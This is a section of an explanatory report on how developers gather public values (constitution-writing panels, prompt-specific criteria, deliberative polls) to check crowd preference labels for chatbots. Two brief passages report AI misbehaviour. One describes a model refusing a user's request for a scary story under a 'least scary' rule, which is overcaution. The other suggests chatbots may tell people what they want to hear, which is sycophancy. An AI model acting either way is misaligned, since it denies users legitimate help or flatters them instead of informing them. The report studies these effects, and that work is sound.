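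To take part, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The researchers added this filter after pilot participants without it submitted more spam. They assumed it would not distort the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the panel is better described as a sample of Americans who were already following AI.

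The instructions asked participants to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants saw statements such as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive" and voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. After at least 30 votes, participants could add statements of their own. They saw no sample replies and had no discussion. In total, they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which is in fact the number of votes per statement.)

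The researchers then turned the statements into a list of 75 clauses:

1. They cut the 1,127 statements to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and anything they considered irrelevant. The last category included demands that training on principles could not meet, for example that the AI should report illegal activity.
2. They scored each remaining statement by how widely different groups of voters agreed with it.
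3. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own list.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing replies. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The score in step 2 is called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns, which in this case produced two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. For a statement s, the score is the product of the estimated agreement in each group:

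GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Suppose that 86% of each group agrees with one statement. Its score is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with another statement, about 86% of all participants agree with it too, but it scores only 0.67. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the first statement would make the list.

This protects the smaller group from having rules imposed on it, but it also removes the subjects that divide people. Participants voted on whether the AI should put the common good above individual rights and whether it should put personal responsibility above collective welfare. Neither statement passed, and the final list takes no position on the conflict. A developer can't use a reference that covers only points of broad agreement to check which way crowd labels lean on the subjects it leaves out.

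Merging also made small changes to the content. One participant's statement asked for balanced information reflecting both sides of the political spectrum. Another asked for all sides of "a question or political disagreement". The researchers combined these with a third statement into a clause that favours balanced and objective information on all sides of "a situation". The clause would still favour the balanced reply on basic income, but it doesn't mention politics, as two of its three source statements did.

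Because participants voted on abstract statements, some may not have foreseen how a clause would work in practice. One clause favours the response that is "least scary". A model the researchers trained on the list refused a user's request for a scary story about death. People who voted for the clause may have been thinking of threats rather than fiction. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing participants examples of model behaviour would help.

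Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's clauses and another on Anthropic's principles, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less bias than the Anthropic one on all nine social dimensions of a test of stereotypes, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

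About half of the ideas in the public's list also appear in Anthropic's. Among the differences, Huang and colleagues highlight the public's greater emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. Bergman and colleagues found the same emphasis in much smaller groups, using a different method. Huang and colleagues had primed participants slightly, since one of their starting statements asked for balance on controversial political issues. Even so, the agreement makes it less likely that STELA's result came entirely from its choice of samples.

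### Public goals and expert rules

Some of the public's clauses are too vague to apply without making a new value judgment. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a clause that favours the response with "the most good qualities". Whoever applies it has to decide what counts as good, which takes that decision away from the public.

Asking the public for more precise rules creates a different difficulty, because their answers depend on their predictions as well as their values. Someone who wants above all for a user in a health crisis to survive may prefer the reply that seems most likely to save the user. If they misjudge which reply would help, their vote reflects that mistake too. People who share a goal may also appear to disagree because they expect different results. Konya and colleagues therefore asked the public only about goals, and asked experts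 to write the rules for reaching them.

They tried this on three categories of mental health requests, from general information to emergencies. Each category involved about 600 US participants, in two online sessions of about 300 people each, and seven mental health professionals. The first session introduced the category with examples and encouraged participants to think about their own experience and the trade-offs. Participants then proposed outcomes a chatbot should bring about, outcomes it should avoid, and values it should respect. This produced more than 1,000 statements.

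The researchers estimated agreement with each statement in many segments of the population, including age groups, religions and political parties, and took the lowest figure as the statement's score. If 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans agreed, and no other segment was lower, the score would be 60%. GPT-4 combined statements that scored above about 50% into a draft list of objectives, which the professionals revised in a workshop. In the second session, participants voted on each objective and on the list as a whole. An objective stayed on the list if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the least supportive segment. The researchers describe these thresholds as somewhat arbitrary.

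Support for the complete lists was 96% to 98%. The professionals then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each category. For example, one objective is that a user in crisis should avoid impulsive actions, so one rule prohibits the chatbot from offering unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as leaving a partner.

Konya and colleagues suspect that this near-unanimity comes from separating goals from predictions, because an earlier process that asked the public about a whole policy on mental health reached 76%. They didn't compare the two approaches directly. The objectives may also be easier to support because they are general. Few people would vote against compassion, but two raters who both value it can still choose different replies.

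The participants also weren't typical in their attitudes to AI, since only 19% were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% in a national survey. The division of labour depends on experts whom the public accepts. Mental health professionals are a fairly obvious choice for advice about a crisis, but people who disagree about basic income may also disagree about which economists to trust.

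### Predicting the missing votes

Nobody can vote on a thousand statements, so most of the possible votes in a large panel are missing. Participants in the Collective Constitutional AI project cast 38,252 votes, which is at most 14% of the possible votes on the 275 statements left after moderation. In the first sessions of Chain of Alignment, about 10 of some 300 participants voted on each statement, so roughly 97% of the votes behind the estimates were predicted.

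Polis simply fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement before sorting people into opinion groups. Remesh, the platform that Konya and colleagues used, predicts missing votes by combining a language model's representation of the statement's text with patterns in the votes people did cast. It might predict that someone will support a statement because they supported others with a similar meaning, or because people with a similar voting record supported it.

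These predictions can affect which values are kept. If a segment makes up a tenth of a 300-person panel and 10 people vote on each statement, the segment supplies about one actual vote per statement. A score based on the least supportive segment then depends almost entirely on predictions. In the second session of Chain of Alignment, participants voted directly on the objectives. Those votes could catch an objective that had been wrongly accepted, but couldn't restore a statement that the predictions had wrongly ruled out.

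Developers usually report what share of hidden votes these methods predict correctly. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, argue that this isn't enough. In their illustration, a method predicts 75% of the hidden votes correctly but cuts the apparent support for one proposal from 80% to 40%. This can happen because accuracy is averaged over all votes, while the errors may be concentrated on one proposal or one group of people.

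The researchers propose several additional checks:

- **Approval.** For each statement, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for its approval rate from the real votes. They then count how many statements still fall within their interval after the predicted votes are added.
- **Group differences.** They find the group whose approval of a statement changes most when predictions replace real votes, and average this largest change over all statements.
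- **Voting blocs.** They sort people by their voting patterns before and after filling the gaps, and measure how similar the two sets of blocs are.

The check on group differences matters most for methods that look for agreement across groups. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of men and women, and 90% of the men and 50% of the women support a statement. A method that predicts 70% for both groups would get the overall figure right. But it would overstate women's support by 20 percentage points, and a divisive statement could be mistaken for consensus.

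Lequeu and colleagues compared prediction methods on data that included four new consultations, with almost 90,000 participants and a million votes in 22 languages. Methods with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of opinion.

The approval check is weak when there are few real votes. If 8 of 10 people support a statement, the researchers' confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so even a badly wrong prediction could pass. For a reference panel, it would be safer to use predictions only to shortlist statements, add a few that narrowly missed the cut, and have every participant vote on all of them.

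### Written criteria for each prompt

General rules need interpretation before anyone can use them to choose between two replies. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this interpretation in *CoVal* by asking roughly 1,000 people from 19 countries what they wanted from replies to particular prompts. OpenAI published the resulting dataset in January 2026.

Each participant saw up to 20 invented requests on subjects where values matter. For each request, they ranked four possible replies. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10, with positive numbers for things the reply should do and negative numbers for things it should avoid. They could also write and rate their own criteria, which no other participant saw.

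The researchers used language models to remove unusable entries, such as "I like this" or an instruction to both stay neutral and take a side. This left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. On average, a prompt had 15.4 criteria from about 17 people. If everyone who saw a prompt rated the same six ready-made criteria, more than half of the criteria were rated only by the person who wrote them.

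One of the prompts asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants wanted the reply to cite real trials, present arguments for and against, and avoid hinting that poorer people are lazy. The average rating was negative for a criterion that the reply should take a clear, one-sided stance, and positive for one that it should stay neutral unless the evidence for or against was overwhelming. The full version of the dataset keeps all usable criteria, even where they conflict.

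A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict or repeat each other. Language models did much of the merging and selection, with human review. Under the core criteria for basic income, a reply should include evidence from trials, cover the pros and cons thoroughly, avoid suggesting that poorer people are lazy, and discuss the effect on people's incentive to work. Reply A, which leaves out the objections, would fail at least the second. However, a developer who used only the core version wouldn't see the exception for overwhelming evidence.

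To score a reply with the full version, the researchers add up the weights of the criteria that it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. If n people rated a criterion, its weight is

weight = average rating × n^(1/4)

The formula gives some credit for wider support, but a criterion that 16 people rated 3 on average still has a weight of 6, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated 6. With the core version, the score is the share of criteria that the reply meets.

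### Do the written criteria predict preferences?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new replies to 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, they had a language model write two new versions of the reply that participants had originally ranked highest. One version added material to meet up to three of the criteria, while the other aimed only for general helpfulness and clarity. A group of 685 original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries then ranked the three replies.

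When the scores of two replies differed, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The result was similar for returning and new participants, and for the full and core versions. The researchers also combined all the rankings for each prompt into one crowd ranking. Scores from the full version matched the crowd's order for 75% of pairs, and scores from the core version matched it for 76%.

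The scores matched the crowd's ranking better than they matched individual choices because individuals disagree. If 60% of people prefer reply A, a score that favours A will match the majority every time but only 60% of the individual votes. An accuracy of about 60% may therefore be close to the best possible on a contested item, but well short of it where nearly everyone agrees.

The appendix reports lower agreement on the original four replies, where the scores matched the crowd's ranking on only 61% of pairs with the full version and 58% with the core version. This is surprising because the people who supplied the criteria had just read and ranked those same replies. Hitzig and colleagues warn against a direct comparison and note that the original replies covered a wider range of scores. But a wider range should have made the task easier, since they also found that larger differences in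 score made preferences more predictable.

The follow-up study may overstate how well the scores predict people's preferences among ordinary replies, because one of its three replies was rewritten to meet the criteria. People may have liked the added material for some other reason, such as its length or detail. A developer checking existing crowd labels should probably expect agreement of around 60% rather than 75%.

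Even so, the result is somewhat more encouraging than the one from PRISM, where people's general statements about what they valued correlated only weakly with their later ratings. Criteria for a specific prompt seem to carry at least some information about which reply people will prefer. They also let researchers inspect a disagreement by removing a criterion that some people object to and seeing whether the ranking of the models changes.

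CoVal still comes from a crowd. Participants worked alone, without hearing other people's reasons or receiving balanced information about the subject. They ranked the replies before rating the criteria, so some of the reasons may be after-the-fact justifications. The ready-made criteria may also have suggested concerns that participants would not have raised themselves. Criteria collected this way can help explain a crowd's labels, but to serve as an independent check, they would have to come from different people, preferably with more time and information.

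### Output, cost, depth and coverage

Only part of the cost of these methods is public. Bergman and colleagues paid each STELA participant $150 for two hours, which came to $6,600 in total, excluding the cost of the moderator, the experts and the researchers' time. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Hitzig and colleagues give comparable figures for their participants, so the table describes the work involved rather than its cost.

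| Process | Output | Cost | Depth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small discussion groups (STELA, CALMA) | Rules or named dimensions, with reasons; STELA also has ratings of sample replies | High per person: two hours each in STELA, plus moderation, expert review and coding | Greatest: people explain their views and hear others' | 44 people in STELA and 26 in CALMA, with few samples or a single use |
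| Large panels that propose and vote (Collective Constitutional AI, Chain of Alignment) | General rules or goals, with a measure of support | Lower per person, but about 1,000 people, or 600 people and seven experts for each category of request | Limited: votes on short statements, with little or no exchange of reasons | Many people and topics, but contested statements tend to drop out |
| Written criteria for each prompt (CoVal) | Weighted criteria that apply to one prompt | About 1,000 people with up to 20 prompts each, plus cleaning and merging by language models | Moderate: individual reasons tied to actual replies, but no discussion | 986 prompts, with about 17 people for each |

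## Whether deliberated judgments make a fit standard

STELA's participants discussed each chatbot reply before giving a final rating, while CoVal's participants ranked replies on their own. A developer choosing between such references has to decide which kind of answer should count when they conflict. The options are the judgments people reach after learning about and discussing a question, their immediate preferences, and expert judgments or written guidelines.

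### Considered, immediate and expert judgments

The case for considered judgments comes mainly from deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, argue that ordinary polls mostly record the answers of people who have barely thought about the question. They want people to discuss the question, supporting claims with reasonably accurate facts, answering arguments with counterarguments, and considering every view that has substantial public support. Participants should also listen with respect and judge arguments on their merits, whoever makes them. These rules concern only procedure, so people who disagree about basic income, for example, could still accept them.

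Someone who judged the two basic income replies after such a discussion would know what trials of the policy had found. They would have heard from people who might depend on the payment and people who expected to pay for it, and they could explain their choice. They would also be more likely to notice the objections reply A leaves out. Fishkin and Luskin report that people's views on policy fit their values and factual beliefs more closely after deliberation than before, as one would expect if they had worked out their reasons.

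However, users don't deliberate before reading a chatbot's reply. They keep using an assistant or abandon it according to what they like at the time, and a developer who overrides those preferences is giving people what they would want if they knew and thought more. Many users would find that paternalistic. Deliberation may also be unnecessary. *Fishkin and Luskin reply to Lupia* attributes to the political scientist Arthur Lupia, and disputes, the view that ordinary people use shortcuts and simple cues to reach much the same views as they would with far more knowledge and thought. A Danish deliberative poll before the 2000 referendum on the euro hardly changed how people intended to vote, presumably because six earlier referendums on European matters had already informed them.

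The argument for immediate preferences works best where the user is the only person affected and can see what is good or bad about a reply. Users know whether they found an explanation clear or a tone irritating, and a panel should not correct them. The argument works less well for reply A, because a user who has never heard the objections to a basic income can't mark the reply down for omitting them.

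There is a good case for deferring to specialists on safety. Whether a drug dose is dangerous is a factual question, and a vote among well-informed citizens is a poor way to answer it. Unsafe replies can also hurt people outside the conversation, such as the target of a threat, so the user's satisfaction matters little. Written guidelines help a company treat similar cases alike and give outsiders a standard to hold it to. Coyne accepts that raters who supply evidence about difficult facts should have relevant expertise, even if this excludes everyone else.

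Whether a reply is too harmful to give depends both on facts and on how much risk is acceptable in return for useful information. Knowing pharmacology doesn't settle the second question. Coyne adds that people exposed to a harm can often anticipate it when outsiders cannot, which is a reason to consult them alongside the experts.

A developer can use different standards for different parts of the labelling task. Coyne recommends dividing the task into separate dimensions and deciding the raters' role in each. For the basic income item, economists could check the figures in both replies, users could judge which is easier to read, and a panel could decide whether a one-sided reply is acceptable on a contested policy. The developer would then have to be honest about who decided what. Coyne warns that a company can advertise public input while keeping most of the control, so that responsibility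 for harmful replies appears to pass to the public.

Considered judgments are therefore a plausible standard for contested questions of value. How good a standard they are depends on how deliberation affects people's opinions.

### What a deliberative poll measures

The organisers first interview a random sample of the population and invite them to take part. Those who accept receive a briefing that sets out the main arguments for and against each proposal. Over a weekend they discuss the proposals in small groups with trained moderators and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they fill in the original questionnaire again, in private. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first such poll, which brought 301 people from across Britain to Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime.

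The final answers are an estimate of what the whole population would think if everyone could deliberate in the same way. The difference between the first and final answers is less informative than it looks, because opinion may have shifted among people who took no part. The news may have changed, or answering the questionnaire once may have started people thinking. Organisers can measure such shifts with a control group, whose members answer both questionnaires but don't deliberate. If P₁ and P₂ are the panel's average answers before and after, and K₁ and K₂ are the control group's, then

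effect of deliberation = (P₂ − P₁) − (K₂ − K₁)

Suppose the share of a panel that prefers reply A falls from 55% to 40% after deliberation. Over the same period, the press reports on a disappointing basic income trial, and the share in a control group that doesn't deliberate falls from 55% to 53%. Deliberation then accounts for 13 points of the panel's 15-point fall, and outside events for the other two.

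The panel's starting figure also helps explain why its final figure differs from the crowd's. If panel members first judge the replies through the crowd's interface, any gap between their initial 55% and the crowd's 60% comes from who took part or from chance. The 20-point gap between the crowd's 60% and the panel's final 40% then consists of five points from the choice of people or chance, 13 from deliberation and two from outside events.

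A control group can't show which part of the process changed people's minds. Fishkin and Luskin list this as an open question, and the answer affects cost. If most of the change came from the briefing, a developer could send it to thousands of raters and skip the weekend of discussion. Adding a group that read the briefing but didn't discuss it would help settle the question.

Opinions often change during deliberation. Fishkin and Luskin report a statistically significant net change on well over half of the policy questions they asked. In a 1999 poll on whether Australia should become a republic, support for the referendum proposal rose by 16 percentage points, and the share of participants who knew how the prime minister could remove the president rose from 16% to 73%. Across several polls, the participants who knew most at the end accounted for a disproportionate part of the net change.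 This fits the claim that information drives the shifts, although people who learn a lot in a weekend may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Fishkin and Luskin have spent years developing and promoting the method. Gastil (2018) is more guarded. After reviewing dozens of studies in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, he finds that discussion can improve people's understanding and judgment, but only when the format deals with problems such as poorly managed conflict and groups too alike to disagree.

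### A deliberative poll about chatbots

In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team to hold a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part, in separate panels for Brazil (336), Germany (402), Spain (414) and the United States (393). Another 1,108 people served as controls. The participants discussed 38 proposals in small online groups. Software managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members to talk and intervened when people were uncivil.

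The table gives the share of each panel that supported four of the proposals before and after deliberation. It doesn't subtract changes in the control groups.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users with every reply that they are talking to a chatbot | 28% → 27% | 20% → 12% | 22% → 6% | 34% → 19% |
| Use a person's past conversations, even without telling them | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
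| Draw perspectives from the user's national organisations, unless these conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 53% → 61% | 58% → 70% | 60% → 68% | 51% → 62% |
| Use people's online activity to personalise replies | 70% → 65% | 33% → 32% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 43% |

On the first three proposals, support moved in the same direction in all four countries. Support for using online activity barely moved, and the Brazilian and German panels remained 33 points apart on it after considering the same arguments. Developers therefore still need to name a target population when they use deliberated judgments. Using the Brazilian panel as a benchmark for labels meant to reflect German values would probably introduce a large error.

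Part of the change came from people who had started without an opinion. In Germany, the share who agreed that chatbots meant to provide information should give predictable answers rose from 63% to 75%, while "don't know" answers fell from 14% to 3%. Among those who gave an opinion, support rose only from about 74% to 77%, so deliberation here seems to have helped people form opinions more than it changed existing ones.

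The control groups may not have perfectly matched the people who deliberated. Of the people invited to deliberate, 39% took part, while 74% of those assigned to the control groups completed the second survey. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than completing a survey, so the people who deliberated may have been unusually interested in the subject.

The panels also voted on general policies and didn't judge any chatbot replies. Their answers could serve as reference values, but a developer would still need a panel to judge the same items as the crowd. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, covers an October 2024 follow-up that moved on to AI agents, systems that can act on a user's behalf.

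### Deliberative polls as a yardstick for chatbots

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) already uses deliberative polls as a standard, but for chatbots' influence on people's opinions rather than for preference labels. It takes 65 proposals from four American polls. One was the US part of Meta's forum. The other three, called America in One Room, were held between 2019 and 2022, had 523, 582 and 962 participants, and covered subjects such as taxes, energy and voting rules.

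The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

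Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with a chatbot. If there were no real association, one that strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time on the political questions and 1% on those about chatbots. The people who talked about travel showed no clear association, but they were a much smaller group, so chance could more easily have hidden one.

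The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the original deliberative polls but hardly changed after conversations with a chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the chatbot may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views are less likely to do.

The study can't show that deliberation improves opinions, because the researchers assume it does. They defend the assumption by pointing to the procedure, since people can agree that balanced discussion is a fair way to change minds without agreeing on where it should lead. They acknowledge that somebody has to choose the briefing material, that the underlying ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and that poll results go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. A chatbot could also improve on a poll by supplying a fact missing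 from the briefing, and it would score lower as a result.

Hewitt and colleagues don't suggest that developers train models to match the polls. Correcting crowd labels towards a panel's judgments is close to doing that, so the panel needs stronger justification than a monitoring tool does.

The results give some indirect support. A weekend with strangers and ten minutes with a chatbot, though very different experiences, moved average opinion in similar directions. This makes it less likely that the polls' results came from particular moderators or from pressure within the groups. But chatbots and the people who write briefings may draw on the same published opinion, and so could share its slant.

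### What changes when people deliberate

Discussion can change what people think a question means as well as how they answer it. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in Montréal in which 12 residents, in three groups, rated pictures of streets on accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity, first alone and then collectively after discussion. In several cases, the discussion led people to reinterpret a criterion, notice different features or revise an earlier rating, and the collective ratings weren't simply averages of the individual ones.

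Crowd labels may also disagree with a panel's judgments because the two groups interpret the instructions differently. For example, the panel may decide that a "balanced" reply gives each argument space in proportion to the evidence, while the crowd takes it to mean equal space for both sides. The developer should then rewrite the instructions, since giving some raters more weight wouldn't solve the problem. The Montréal groups were small, and their collective final ratings make it hard to tell how many members privately agreed.

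In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment that varied how people prepared for a discussion. They recruited Americans online, and 1,173 completed the study in 391 groups of three. Each participant read a short neutral text about one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. They then spent seven minutes answering questions from a chatbot that helped them examine their own views, writing answers to similar questions alone, or watching an unrelated video. Every group then discussed the policy by text.

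| Preparation | Change before the discussion | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Written reflection alone | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The figures are average changes in a person's rating on a seven-point scale, ignoring direction. Guided reflection made some of the change happen earlier but didn't increase the total, and the differences between the three totals were well within what chance could produce. The average direction of change didn't differ between the arms either. This is mildly reassuring for a benchmark, because the results didn't depend much on how people prepared. All three arms included a discussion, so comparing them doesn't test whether discussion itself has an effect.

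Li and colleagues also had a language model score the discussions on qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video. Higher-scoring discussions didn't lead to more opinion change, so organisers can't use the size of the change to judge how well people deliberated.

Even the people who watched the video changed their ratings by 0.24 points on average before any discussion, and about one in six gave a different answer. Some of the change in every arm is probably ordinary instability in survey answers, so counting every changed answer as an effect of deliberation would overstate that effect.

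### Objections and how to test them

If crowd labels are suspect because raters construct their preferences on the spot, the same complaint applies to a panel whose members construct theirs over a weekend. Supporters of deliberation can accept this, because they want people's answers to depend on facts and arguments. They would worry only if the answers also depended on the order of the agenda or on who was in the room. Organisers can test for this with parallel panels, drawing two from the same population and giving them the same replies to judge, but varying the wording, the agenda and the staff. If the panels' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the procedure has shaped the result.

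Panels may also follow their most confident members. Fishkin and Luskin reply that large majorities of participants said afterwards that the discussion wasn't dominated by a few people. In one analysis, traits such as education and sex explained almost none of the differences in how people changed their views. Neither finding rules out dominance, because participants may not notice a fluent speaker leading them, and such a speaker could come from any background. A better check is to record who talks most and test whether the others move towards that person's initial opinions. Fishkin and Luskin planned a similar test for members of privileged groups, such as educated white men.

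Facilitators and briefing writers have more influence than any participant. Rotating facilitators among the groups would show whether some consistently get different results. Meta's forum avoided differences between human moderators by using software, but any slant in the software or the briefing would have reached every group. After the forum, the share of participants who thought that AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, including from 66% to 75% in Spain. The participants may simply have learned something about AI, and an advisory committee had vetted the briefing, but Meta sells AI products and helped to run the event. The organisers could have tested for a slant by giving half of the groups, chosen at random, a second briefing written by critics of the industry.

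The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion pushes groups further in the direction they already lean, because members hear more arguments for the popular side and want to fit in. Fishkin and Luskin found that about half of the small groups in their polls became more extreme in this way, so there was no general tendency. They credit this result to the balance of arguments, the absence of any need to reach a verdict, and the confidential final questionnaire. The Danish poll offers some evidence about the role of balanced arguments. While preparing at home, supporters and opponents of the euro mostly learned facts that suited their own side, but during the weekend they learned more of the facts that suited the other side.

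Groups can also converge without becoming more extreme. In all three arms of Li and colleagues' experiment, the distance between a group's most extreme opinions shrank during discussion, by 0.37 to 0.56 points. That could reflect persuasion or a wish to be agreeable. Private ratings before and after the discussion, like STELA's, help to separate the two, and interviewing people again some months later would help further. If people have returned to their old opinions but still remember the facts, social pressure is a likely explanation. If they have also forgotten the facts, their new opinions may have depended on remembering them.

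The last objection is that deliberation makes panel members less representative. By the end of a weekend, they know more than the public they are supposed to represent, and the public might reject their conclusions. Fishkin and Luskin welcome this difference because they want to learn what people would think under better conditions. A developer who claims to speak for users needs a further justification for relying on the panel. The organisers should first compare the panel's starting opinions with those of the people who declined to take part, to check that the panel resembled the public. They could then show the panel's reasons to a fresh sample of the public. If those people move towards the panel's view, the panel has a better claim to represent what the public would think under better conditions. If they don't, the panel's judgments may depend on the experience of deliberating, which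 few users will have.

### Minimum conditions for a benchmark

The most important condition is that a second panel, drawn independently from the same population, reaches similar judgments on the same replies. If 40% of one panel prefers reply A and 58% of another does, and chance can't explain the difference, a developer has no grounds for calling the crowd's 60% an error. Meta's four panels don't test this, because each represented a different country. STELA held two discussions for each community, but the groups were tiny and the researchers chose the second group's samples partly in response to the first group.

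Agreement isn't sufficient, because two panels with the same slanted briefing could make the same mistake. The panels should have separate facilitators and, if possible, briefings by separate teams. A usable benchmark also needs the following:

1. **A stated scope.** The organisers name the target population and the questions on which the panel's judgment will count. Factual claims go to people qualified to check them.
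2. **Real deliberation.** *Deliberative Distortions* treats deliberation as the high end of a continuum, with most everyday discussion much closer to the bottom. The organisers should therefore record what people learned and whether they heard the main arguments on each side.
3. **Private ratings of actual replies, before and after discussion.** Members should be able to record that they have no preference. In another part of the Montréal project, residents compared pairs of AI-generated images 2,100 times and chose the neutral option in 52% of cases. A forced choice would have turned those answers into apparent preferences.
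4. **A control group.** Its members rate the same replies twice without deliberating, and the organisers report how many people dropped out of each group.
5. **A later re-interview.** The organisers ask at least some of the panel to judge the replies again after several months.
6. **A record of remaining disagreement.** Mushkani proposes a public register that separates criteria on which people have negotiated a shared benchmark from those still in dispute. Developers shouldn't use the disputed ones to mark crowd labels as wrong.

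## Comparing crowd labels with reference values

A crowd label is usually a choice between two replies, but a panel may have produced ratings, rules or written criteria. Analysts need both groups' views in the same form before they can measure how they differ. They can ask the panel to judge some of the crowd's items, have someone apply the panel's rules to those items, or score the replies against the panel's written criteria.

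### Judging the same items

The comparison needs the least interpretation when both groups judge the same items. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,000 AI-generated images in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*. They recruited 630 raters, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to score images for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. About 32 raters scored each image. Five professional raters, trained in safety policy, had already marked each image as safe, unsafe or unsure. These experts applied written guidelines rather than values worked out by a panel, but the comparison works the same way.

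The two groups answered in different formats, so the researchers took the most common answer from each and then had to decide which crowd score counted as "unsafe". The wording of the question also affected the scores. Raters scored each image once for how harmful it was to them and again for how harmful it might be to other people. Men's average rose from 0.85 on the first question to 1.24 on the second, and women's from 1.08 to 1.33. If a crowd answers one of these questions and a panel answers the other, they may seem to disagree even if they would have given the same answers to the same question.

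The choice of items also affects the result. Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured images that had divided the experts. All five experts had agreed that an image was unsafe for 44% of the source collection, but for only 5.5% of the images in the study. A developer can't use agreement on such a difficult set to estimate how often the crowd and the experts would agree on an ordinary batch.

A panel can judge very few items if it discusses each one. STELA's groups discussed six to ten conversations in 90 minutes, so most of a large preference dataset has to be checked some other way.

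### Applying the panel's rules

Rules can cover items the panel never saw, if someone applies them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a large trial of this step. The roughly 1,000 people whose criteria went into CoVal had ranked four replies to each prompt. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI wrote these rules itself and used the crowd to check them, but the same method could check a crowd against a panel's rules.

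Some of the disagreement may come from people reading a rule differently, as with STELA's rule on political issues. Under the Model Spec, a model should fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Readers could disagree about whether this permits reply A, since the user didn't ask for an argument for a basic income.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) measured how much such readings vary. Five open-weight models judged whether chatbot replies from real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles. For 20 of the rules, more than half of the conversations did not get a unanimous verdict.

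A single dissenter is enough to break unanimity, so five judges will split on about half of the items even if each independently departs from the usual answer only 13% of the time. But for some rules the models split on more than 85% of the conversations, which would require each judge to depart from the usual answer about a third of the time. One of these rules required a reply to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to look for in an answer to an everyday request.

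The researchers then told the models how to interpret five of the most disputed rules, such as narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models got no such instruction. Instructions can therefore make judges more consistent without necessarily making them right, since five models told to read a rule narrowly may agree with one another even if the panel meant it broadly. The panel should decide which reading it intends, and its members should judge a sample of the items themselves so that analysts can compare their judgments with the model's.

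Having models simulate the panel's discussion is not a good substitute for it. In a preliminary experiment for *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers took 336 remarks that two experts had labelled differently before agreeing on a label through discussion. The researchers gave each expert's original label to a copy of GPT-4o, by then an old model, and had the two copies debate for up to ten rounds. The copies reached the experts' final decision only about half the time. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between those labels at random would have done about as well.

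### Scoring replies on written criteria

Adding up criteria written for a particular prompt can also distort the comparison. A reply that covers more points tends to meet more criteria, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that a full score on some of CoVal's longer lists would require an overly long answer. If the crowd also favours long replies, the scores will agree with its labels and the bias towards length will go unnoticed.

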